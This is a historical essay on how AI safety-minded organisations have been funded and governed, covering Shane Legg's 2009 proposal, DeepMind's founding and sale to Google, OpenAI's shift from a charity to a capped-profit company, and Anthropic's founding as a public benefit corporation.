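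Karnofsky wrote in his response to Muehlhauser that a charity with a narrow task, such as working out how to give an AI provably safe goals, can say what it will deliver and when. Outsiders can compare it with other groups and criticise what it produces. Donors have much less to judge when a charity promises to reduce AI risk in general and spends most of its time building a community of supporters, so they need far more confidence in its staff.

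This would have met many of the objections to his market test. A narrow task would not have required customers, and the staff could have picked one that was part of their real work. The task would not have settled what to do with results too dangerous to publish, but the charity could have shown those in confidence to a few outside experts. Somebody would have had to choose experts who did not already agree with the charity, and in 2011 most people Karnofsky would have trusted were ignoring the subject.

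## 2009 to 2023: Shane Legg's proposal and DeepMind

Eighteen months before Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute about products, Shane Legg criticised it for relying entirely on one approach. Legg, a New Zealander, had worked as a software engineer, mostly at American AI companies, before his doctorate in the theory of machine intelligence. *Machine Super Intelligence*, a notice for one of his talks (estropico, 2009), mentions that he had also won a $10,000 Canadian prize that carried the Institute's name.

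In August 2009, Legg wrote a blog post called "Funding safe AGI". His impression from the outside was that the Institute considered AGI too dangerous for anything but a single, centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design. He thought that betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" was almost certain to fail. He proposed a parent organisation, "a kind of AGI VC company", that would work as follows:

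1. It backs several promising teams.
2. It drops teams that make no progress and picks up new ones with new ideas.
3. It develops general ideas about AGI safety in the background.
4. Once a team starts to make serious progress, the focus moves to making that team's design as safe as possible.

Backing several teams raises the chance that at least one will build AGI. If each has an independent 5% chance, an organisation that backs ten has a 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, chance of success. But if nobody knows how to make the winning design safe, that 40% is the chance of an unsafe AGI. Dropping slow teams could increase the danger, because a team that spends a year looking for dangerous errors may look much like one that is stuck.

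### Would safety work have time to catch up?

Legg's plan depends on serious progress becoming visible while there is still time to act on it. Legg himself gave a reason to doubt this on 31 October 2009, in a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide. Legg expected that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would be trying to build brain-like AGI, and some with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. There would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

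In this scenario, the promising result serves as a warning, but it also brings on the danger by persuading someone to provide the supercomputer. A parent organisation could keep its own team off the machine until the design was safe, but it could not stop other teams. Wood thought it would be very hard to redirect researchers working independently all over the world. One of his readers suggested that people could probably make AGI friendly only after they understood it, which might be too late.

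Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already disagreed about how much warning there would be when they debated the likelihood of a hard takeoff online in late 2008. Hanson expected more gradual progress, which would suit Legg's plan, whereas the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky expected would ruin it. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had "never held out much hope" for taking safety results to some AGI project that was about to destroy the world. The parent organisation in Legg's plan would at least own the project, so it could insist that the team listen. But the team might find that it could not make its design safe without starting again.

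Legg seems to have expected several years of warning before human-level AGI. At the end of 2011, he wrote that it was most likely to arrive in 2025, and that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI", with basic vision, movement and language, within eight years. That would leave at least five years between the two, which is a reasonable period for safety research if the proto-AGI's owners choose to use it for that.

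### An investor at a charity's conference

In 2010, Legg founded a single company in London, DeepMind, with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, without setting up the parent organisation he had proposed. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, had run a video game studio before taking a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. He had known Suleyman since they were teenagers.

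In *From academia to industry*, the abstract of a 2014 talk, Legg described DeepMind's founding as a move out of academia to combine machine learning with neuroscience and create agents with general intelligence. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the Economist's magazine *1843*, Hodson wrote that Hassabis wanted DeepMind to have the drive of a start-up, the brains of a great university and the money of a very large company. Neither account mentions a charity. A charity would have been unattractive to people who wanted to hire quickly, since the Singularity Institute was still short of money after a decade of fundraising.

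The Institute's conference nevertheless helped DeepMind find funding. By Hodson's account, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, and in August 2010 he gave a talk there on a neuroscientific approach to AGI. He mainly needed a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference.

DeepMind raised £2 million. Hodson writes that £1.4 million of this came from Thiel. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) says Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, invested $1.85 million for 25% of the company. On either figure, Thiel put several times as much into DeepMind as he had recently given the Institute in a year. Jaan Tallinn, who later defended the Institute to Karnofsky, and Elon Musk were also early investors.

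Thiel and Tallinn were interested for very different reasons. Tallinn feared an AGI disaster, whereas Thiel had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long. This suggests Karnofsky was right to guess in 2011 that Thiel mainly wanted faster innovation. It also means that Thiel, DeepMind's largest early backer, was unlikely to press the company to slow down.

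Venture funds usually demand proof of feasibility, but DeepMind avoided this by finding a fund whose head already believed in AGI. Hassabis had also outlined a plan to pay for the research by designing games. This would have tested Yudkowsky's warning about interim products, but the company was sold before it needed to carry out the plan.

### Why the founders sold

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million (about $650 million). Hodson wrote that the early investors made a 5,000% return, which would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £71 million. He also wrote that DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell.

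In Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014*, Hassabis estimates that DeepMind would have needed about $7 billion to keep up with the technology giants, when he could barely raise $10 million at a time. The company had no product or revenue. Its researchers earned $100,000 a year, and larger companies were offering some of them as much as $10 million.

The two accounts are compatible if DeepMind could pay its current staff but could not keep them, or buy enough computing power, once large technology companies started competing. Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026), which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says it is hard to imagine another path, because only a handful of firms could supply the money and computers that AGI required. London also had far less venture capital than Silicon Valley. In 2003, Hibbard had predicted sales like this one.

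Selling to Google solved DeepMind's money problem. The purchase price went to the shareholders, but Google then covered DeepMind's losses, which reached £282 million in 2017, 141 times what the founders had first raised. That year DeepMind spent £200 million on staff and charged £54 million for services to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015. No donor to AI safety was then giving close to what Google was spending on DeepMind.

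### The ethics board

The founders spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that they hoped would let them take Google's money without giving up control. When the sale became public, The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that Google would set up an AI ethics board as part of the deal. Three years later, the Guardian was still trying to find out what had become of it, in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

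Hodson reported more detail, much of it from one anonymous person familiar with the transaction. This person said that the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London, in the year before the sale. The agreement stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the control of the Ethics Board. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

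The agreement resembles the last step of Legg's 2009 proposal because, in both, special control over the technology begins only when AGI arrives. No source shows that he wrote the agreement with the proposal in mind. Both are weak because somebody has to decide that AGI has arrived. A company can always describe its latest system as useful but not yet AGI, and Google would have had a strong commercial reason to do so.

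### DeepMind Health

Google's treatment of DeepMind's medical work was an early sign of how much independence DeepMind had. In 2016, Suleyman launched DeepMind Health, which developed an app called Streams to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. He promised that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services. He also appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology.

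One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that it was more radical than an ordinary board in one way, because its members owed no duty of confidentiality and could criticise the company openly.

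In November 2018, DeepMind announced that its health division would move into the new Google Health. Hospitals had three days' notice, according to records they released under freedom of information law. DeepMind said that everyone had agreed the merger made sense, that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use patients' data for its other products. So Google had not necessarily broken the promise about data, but the people who made that promise no longer controlled the division, and the panel had no power to stop the transfer. The Review Agreement would not have helped because, as Hodson described it, it was about AGI.

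### The bid for a separate structure

Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders had tried to protect DeepMind from corporate interference, and that he spent several years seeking either a spin-off from Google or a relationship that would let DeepMind operate independently.

Mint, citing Mallaby's biography, describes three years of talks under the code name "Project Mario". Hassabis and Suleyman wanted a semi-independent DeepMind with a nine-member oversight board. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had also suggested a legal structure that non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. The newspaper said Google rejected the request for more independence and ended the talks that year. These accounts of private negotiations come from journalists and biographers,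 and they do not fully agree on how long the talks lasted.

They consistently attribute the failure to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who refused to let AI leave the core of the company. His refusal was reasonable from Google's side. Google had bought DeepMind outright, paid for years of losses and come to depend on AI for its main products. The founders were asking it to keep paying while giving up much of its control, and Google, which had its own shareholders, would have needed a good reason to agree.

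Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, offered $1 billion to back a walkout. Yudkowsky had planned for a similar walkout in 2000, but his engineers would have taken public code with them, while DeepMind's would have left behind their work and Google's computers. Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered less than three years of losses at DeepMind's 2017 rate, and it was a seventh of what Hassabis thought he had needed in 2014. Hassabis stayed, and Suleyman left in 2022 and founded an AI company with Hoffman.

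By then, the same worry about Google's power had been one motive for founding a rival, OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Musk later testified that a 2015 conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page had crystallised his fears about AI.

### The merger with Google Brain

In November 2022, Hassabis told the journalist Billy Perrigo that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in AI to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material, Perrigo (2025) recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. A few weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under Hassabis's leadership.

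Google DeepMind presented the merger as a way to combine the two teams' talent with Google's computing power and create research breakthroughs and products. Hassabis gained a larger organisation and far more computers. But DeepMind, which had spent years trying to keep its distance from Google's business, now had to build the models behind Google's products.

This was also a fair test of Legg's 2009 assumption. Hundreds of millions of people could see the progress for themselves, but with several companies in the race, the first large response was to build competing products faster. Safety research continued, and Legg now leads Google DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety. He was right that different teams would try different ideas and that some would succeed. Investors and technology companies had in effect funded many teams, as he wanted, but no parent organisation could tell the leading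 team to concentrate on safety.

In August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google abolished the post of chief executive, and DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three DeepMind engineers describe the change as a further loss of independence, and one calls it a "small step" in a continuing trend. A Google spokesperson said that Hassabis was taking an expanded role to focus on science and long-term strategy.

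In the same reshuffle, Google allowed Jeff Dean, its previous chief scientist, roughly the arrangement that DeepMind's founders had wanted. Dean left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific experiments. Google will invest in it and supply its computing. Google probably found it easier to agree to this for a new company than for the laboratory that makes its most important models.

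### Who could enforce the promises

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse to sign, and they used it to get a written agreement. After the sale, Google was DeepMind's only shareholder. If the agreement was a contract between Google and DeepMind itself, DeepMind would have had to sue its owner to enforce it. The founders might have been able to enforce it if they had signed it personally, but they worked for Google.

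The founders could also threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. Hodson thought the staff's loyalty to Hassabis gave him considerable power, since Google would rather let DeepMind's researchers work with some independence than lose them to Facebook or Apple. But under the terms of the sale, the founders had to stay for years to collect all their money, and Alphabet reportedly pushed the date back by two years. Hodson estimated Hassabis's stock at about £100 million.

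The founders also could not choose whom they would deal with later. Page sympathised with DeepMind's aims and was the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. Page handed Alphabet over to Pichai in December 2019, and the talks about independence ended within two years.

A stronger agreement would have given an outside body the right to enforce it, or left some voting shares with a foundation that Google did not control. It would also have named its members and defined in advance which capabilities counted as AGI. Google might have paid less for a company with those conditions, or bought a different one. Founders who need billions of dollars can't easily insist on such terms, and they will probably need the money most when the technology is becoming powerful.

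Hassabis has since looked for protection outside the company. In the weeks before he stepped aside, he discussed a new organisation with other laboratories and governments, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026). The industry would pay for it but would not run it. It would test the most advanced models before release, set common safety standards and intervene if a system showed dangerous capabilities. This proposal is milder than Hibbard's, which was for a government regulator with the force of law. But it would also apply to Google's competitors, which a contract between DeepMind and Google could not have bound.

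## 2015 to 2019: OpenAI begins as a charity and adds a company

OpenAI's founders set up a charity in December 2015 and added a company under it in March 2019. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, sold their company to Google and then spent years asking for a structure closer to a charity's.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders included Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher from Google. They wrote that freedom from financial obligations would help them focus on doing good, and that they wanted to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. They would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents. Donors including Musk, Reid Hoffman and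 Peter Thiel had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

The founders also wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", as *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quoted them on the day of the announcement. The sentence on OpenAI's website now ends at "as possible".

OpenAI's reason for starting as a charity was closer to Yudkowsky's 2004 argument, that investors' questions distort a founder's priorities, than to his 2000 objections. The founders also shared Hibbard's worry about owners. Musk wrote in a draft of the announcement dated 8 December 2015 that the power of AI should not be "overly concentrated" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

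Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached trial in 2026, made many of the founders' messages public, and OpenAI released more in its defence. The record is incomplete because both sides had reason to choose messages that helped them and the founders discussed some matters by phone.

### Links to the Singularity Institute

Altman tweeted on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and "was critical in the decision to start openai" (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). In 2015 Altman thanked three others from the earlier debates, Karnofsky, Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, for reading drafts of two blog posts calling for governments to regulate superhuman AI.

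The founders knew the hard takeoff argument too, but they applied it to publishing. They had publicly promised to encourage publication. Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded a message from someone who thought open-source AI was dangerous and linked to a blog post on the subject. Sutskever replied that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should therefore share less science as it got closer to AGI, although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered, "Yup".

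There is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the decision to start OpenAI, but none that he influenced the decision to make it a charity. The released emails about OpenAI's legal form do not mention him or the Institute.

### A charity with start-up pay

Altman first suggested the project to Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought nobody could stop the development of AI, so someone other than Google should develop it first. He proposed that a non-profit would hold the technology for the world, but that the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

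On 24 June he explained how to combine the two. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including him and Musk, would decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. Researchers would receive a salary from the project and shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, which would make their gains "uncorrelated to what they build". Unlike the ten-person team in the earlier example, these researchers would have little financial reason to hurry a release, because a delay would not affect the value of their shares.

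Musk agreed in June but had doubts by 20 November, when Altman sent him a plan for a Delaware non-profit. Its bylaws required the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that combining a salary from the non-profit with Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He thought an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better, but did not say how the non-profit would restrain the company.

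The founders had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman on 22 November that this would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI (2024) reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total was roughly $135 million, or about 14% of the announced sum.

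OpenAI had to compete with companies' salaries from the start. On 21 February 2016, Brockman wrote that the founding team earned $275,000 each, plus stock worth about $260,000 by his figures. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, a researcher OpenAI wanted to hire, $765,000 in cash and shares. Musk replied the next day that OpenAI should offer more, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

Suppliers also attached conditions to their help. On 16 September 2016, Altman forwarded Microsoft's offer to sell OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million. Under the draft terms, OpenAI would evaluate Microsoft's products and "evangelize" them to other developers. Musk said this made him nauseous. Within four days, Microsoft dropped the condition and offered a $50 million deal that either side could end at any time.

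### The computing bill

Sutskever at first thought that the ideas of top researchers mattered more than hardware. On 19 February 2016 he told Musk that large computing clusters were worth having but "play a less important role". A charity could hope to attract a few top researchers.

By 12 June 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to run one experiment across hundreds of chips, and he wrote that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI's own system for playing the video game Dota 2 was improving as the team added computers.

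On 12 July, Sutskever estimated that someone could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. The $10 billion figure was twice the price Hibbard had given for one computer in 2003, and about 74 times what OpenAI ever raised in donations. For the coming year, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that.

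Donors could have paid the first year's hardware bill. If the cost of new hardware tripled each year (an illustrative rate, not Sutskever's), it would be $12 million in the first year, $36 million in the second, $108 million in the third and $972 million by the fifth. OpenAI's $135 million in donations would run out during the third year even if OpenAI paid its staff nothing. The founders therefore had some time, but they could not stay a pure charity for long if they meant to keep up with Google.

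### Musk's terms

Musk and the other founders agreed that summer to look for a new structure. On 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July, Brockman outlined three stages: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a company for research and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project, with "when: ??" in place of a date. On 11 August, OpenAI's system beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step.

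The talks broke down over control. Brockman wrote on 4 September that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the shares. On 13 September, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors, while shares held mainly by Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would elect three. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. Four seats on a board of 16 would give him 25% of the votes.

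The rule for adding directors weakened that promise. A new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven, where they had a majority, for as long as he liked. Making the company a public benefit corporation (PBC) would not have restrained him either, since shareholders keep their votes in a PBC. According to the timeline OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024, Musk had a PBC registered for the purpose on 15 September.

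Sutskever and Brockman rejected Musk's terms in an email to him and Altman on 20 September. They wrote that the terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he now intended. They also wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to prevent an AGI dictatorship, and that they already feared Hassabis could create one at DeepMind. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once a company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. In 2000, Yudkowsky had relied on a threat to resign, and DeepMind's founders were relying on one at the time of the email.

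They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

In the most revealing passage, the two founders admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because "we thought that our equity is good enough". This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's 2004 argument than he had himself, although the founders were swayed by their own stake rather than by an investor's questions, and they noticed it in time.

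Musk replied within minutes that they should either start something of their own or continue as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding them until they firmly committed to staying. Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. The next day Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

### Tesla and Musk's departure

The founders then considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Altman told Musk on 21 January 2018 that members of the safety team had many concerns about it. On 31 January, Musk said he would not support the offering because it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. He added that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

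Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk his own analysis that night. He thought a for-profit OpenAI would attract a lot of investment, but warned that building a product "would steal focus from AI research" and that investors might push the company in the wrong direction. The first warning is the same as Yudkowsky's interim-product argument from 2002, though Karpathy did not mention him and may well have reached it independently.

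Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could pay for research by selling self-driving cars. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February, calling Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". OpenAI would not have needed to create a product, but it would have had to answer to Tesla's shareholders. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected the previous September to buying a chip company through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximise shareholders' returns.

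OpenAI said its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. On 26 December that year, he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### The Charter

In April 2018, between Musk's departure and the creation of the company, OpenAI published a Charter. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid concentrating power unduly. It said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expected to need substantial resources, but promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders. It also expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew.

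OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

This promise was a serious attempt to address the kind of race that Tallinn had described to Karnofsky in 2011. A leading laboratory has less reason to cut short its safety tests if the one behind it has promised to stop competing. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful enough. The promise also required nothing of OpenAI while it was ahead, when its haste would be most dangerous. The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise, according to index.vn.

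OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This premise made the charity so expensive, because it meant that funding safety research required paying to build powerful AI as well. A group that only studied other laboratories' systems would have needed far less than billions of dollars, though it might have had less influence and worse access to the newest models.

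### The capped-profit company

By 25 March 2018, Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the original sum. He had four or five large companies in mind. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a link between Musk and OpenAI, wrote that they seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons".

A year later, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In this legal form, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners share in its profits without running it. The arrangement worked as follows:

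1. The charity's board controlled the partnership through the general partner. Most of OpenAI's staff, about 100 people, now worked for the partnership.
2. Investors and employees were limited partners. They signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake.
3. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership. With the eight directors of March 2019, that meant three at most.
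4. Directors with a stake could not vote where the partners' interests and the charity's mission might conflict, which included any decision to pay investors or staff.
5. Each limited partner had a negotiated limit on returns. For first-round investors it was 100 times their investment, double the figure Altman had considered a year earlier. Anything above the limit went to the charity.

Altman told Musk on 6 March 2019 that OpenAI had made clear to all investors "that they should never expect a profit". The first investors included Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation. Hoffman and Karnofsky were both directors of OpenAI.

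This was formally much stronger than DeepMind's agreement with Google, because OpenAI's charity controlled the company and did not have to wait for AGI to use its power. The first real test of the board's power came in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman.

### When the cap takes effect

TechCrunch illustrated the cap with a $10 million investment, which could return up to $1 billion. The total value the company must reach to produce that return depends on the price the investor paid.

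Suppose the $10 million buys 1% of the company, which values it at $1 billion, and that payouts are proportional to ownership. The investor's 1% reaches the $1 billion cap when the company is worth $100 billion. In general, a cap of 100 times has no effect until the company's value has grown 100-fold since the investor bought in.

| Value of the company | Value of the 1% stake | Investor receives | Charity receives from this stake |
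|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $150 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

If later funding rounds dilute the stake to 0.5%, the threshold rises to a company value of $200 billion. If the contracts paid investors before the charity, those who put in $100 million with returns capped at 100 times would be entitled to the first $10 billion.

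Very few investments reach such a cap. Google's purchase of DeepMind gave the early investors about 51 times their money, so a cap of 100 times would not have reduced their return. Altman's original cap of 50 times would have reduced the £71 million value of Thiel's stake by just over £1 million. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, which its founders expected if they built AGI.

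Later investors negotiated their own terms. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and its returns were rumoured to be capped at 20 times that amount, according to Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. That multiple is much lower, but it would allow Microsoft $20 billion, 20 times as much as the investor in the example. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to a single-digit multiple, as *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* records.

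OpenAI wanted the cap to share AGI's wealth and to make investors less eager to put profit ahead of safety. Weiss doubts that it could have the second effect. In his example, a company worth $100 million has two equal owners and is considering a safety feature. The feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, for instance by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because of its cost. On average the company gains $5 million, so an owner without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. An owner capped at $50 million gets $50 million if it goes well and $45 million if it goes badly, so this owner expects to lose $2.5 million and has a reason to oppose it.

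That is a flaw, but Weiss's example leaves out a benefit. The same owner would also oppose a reckless product launch with the same odds, because someone near the cap gains little from any gamble. Neither effect was likely to be large in 2019, since investors were nowhere near making 100 times their money.

His other, more damaging objection is that technology companies often invest to get early access to a start-up's work, and a cap on payouts does not limit that benefit. He cites a survey of 79 corporate investment funds in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. Zilis's message about access suggests that OpenAI knew about this motive a year before it launched the capped structure.

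### Could donors have paid?

OpenAI argued for the change by saying that a charity could not raise billions of dollars a year, and its own fundraising provides fairly strong evidence for this. On 22 September 2017, Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. By 31 January 2018, Brockman had found that reputable people were willing to donate but had a "very large appetite" for investing.

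Altman had told Zilis that one funder, "Holden" (evidently Karnofsky), was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, which would have covered 1% of Sutskever's $10 billion estimate, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

The partnership was also meant to help OpenAI compete on pay. Brockman wrote in the same January email that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp", and the partnership could offer them a stake like a start-up's. The founders had also considered a fully commercial company but rejected it. In a draft of the 2019 announcement, they wrote that they feared it would mean giving up their mission, but they cut this sentence before publication. Some later critics of OpenAI defended the compromise. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the plan to restructure the company again in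 2025, described the charity's control as a way to harness market forces without letting them overwhelm its purpose.

The case for adding a company is convincing if OpenAI had to compete with Google, but much weaker if its job was to make AI safe. On 17 December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. He may have been counting on money from the first investors, which he had been seeking since April. But a smaller research charity could have lasted much longer on the same sum.

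### What the staff and investors now wanted

Many people felt betrayed by the change. Irpan (2020) summarised their complaint in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. OpenAI was supposed to be above the incentives of ordinary companies, they felt, and now there was one fewer non-profit in AI. They also asked what would stop OpenAI from moving further towards profit, having changed its structure once.

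The new form of pay departed further from the original plan than the cap did. In 2015, Altman had wanted researchers' financial gains to be unrelated to what they built, to remove some of the conflict of interest. In 2019, they could receive a share in OpenAI's own growth. A researcher who thought a model needed another year of tests now had a financial reason not to wait, and so did most of their colleagues. The board could still order the delay, but doing so would go against the financial interests of the people it needed to run the tests.

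The public had no contractual say in the cap. OpenAI said in the announcement that it might update the structure as the world changed, and the press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. After the 2025 restructuring, investors held ordinary shares, apparently without a cap.

OpenAI's public description of itself changed more slowly than its structure. Fortune (2026) found that the charity's filing for 2019 still described its goal as unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. That was true of the charity, but by then most of its staff worked for a partnership that had investors.

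In the March announcement, OpenAI had also written that it would focus only on new AI technologies, not commercial products. It hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI. The draft that Altman sent to Musk on 6 March had allowed for "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing" in the meantime, but the published version did not.

Four months later, OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing would pay for AGI research and that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. He said OpenAI would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission. The charity's board had the legal power to refuse, but each refusal would now risk the money and computers that OpenAI had created the company to get.

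## 2021 to 2026: Anthropic, a company founded with safety as its purpose

Seven employees left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011, and his sister Daniela. Anthropic was a company from the start, whereas OpenAI had spent its first three years as a charity before it added a company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

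### Why they wanted a company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described a choice between two bad options. If careful people did not build AI, the world would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would control it. If they built it too fast, they would be reckless. The founders' middle way was to "build carefully and succeed commercially" and get AI companies to compete on safety.

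Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains how it should work. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract recruits, so competitors have a reason to match them. When people join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

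A charity that only published research could not put the same pressure on rivals, because it would not compete with them for customers. But the strategy doesn't require a public benefit corporation, since an ordinary corporation could also compete on safety.

Amodei's evidence for the race to the top comes mostly from his own recruiting. In at least one public example, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. But Amodei admits the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think getting rivals to copy them justifies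 speeding up that race.

### The case for owning a leading model

There is also an argument from research for building a company like Anthropic:

1. Some dangerous behaviour, such as skilled deception, appears only in capable models, so researchers who study weak models may learn little about it.
2. Developers control access to the strongest models.
3. A safety-minded group that wants full access therefore has to build a strong model itself.
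4. This costs more than donors can give, so the group needs investors.

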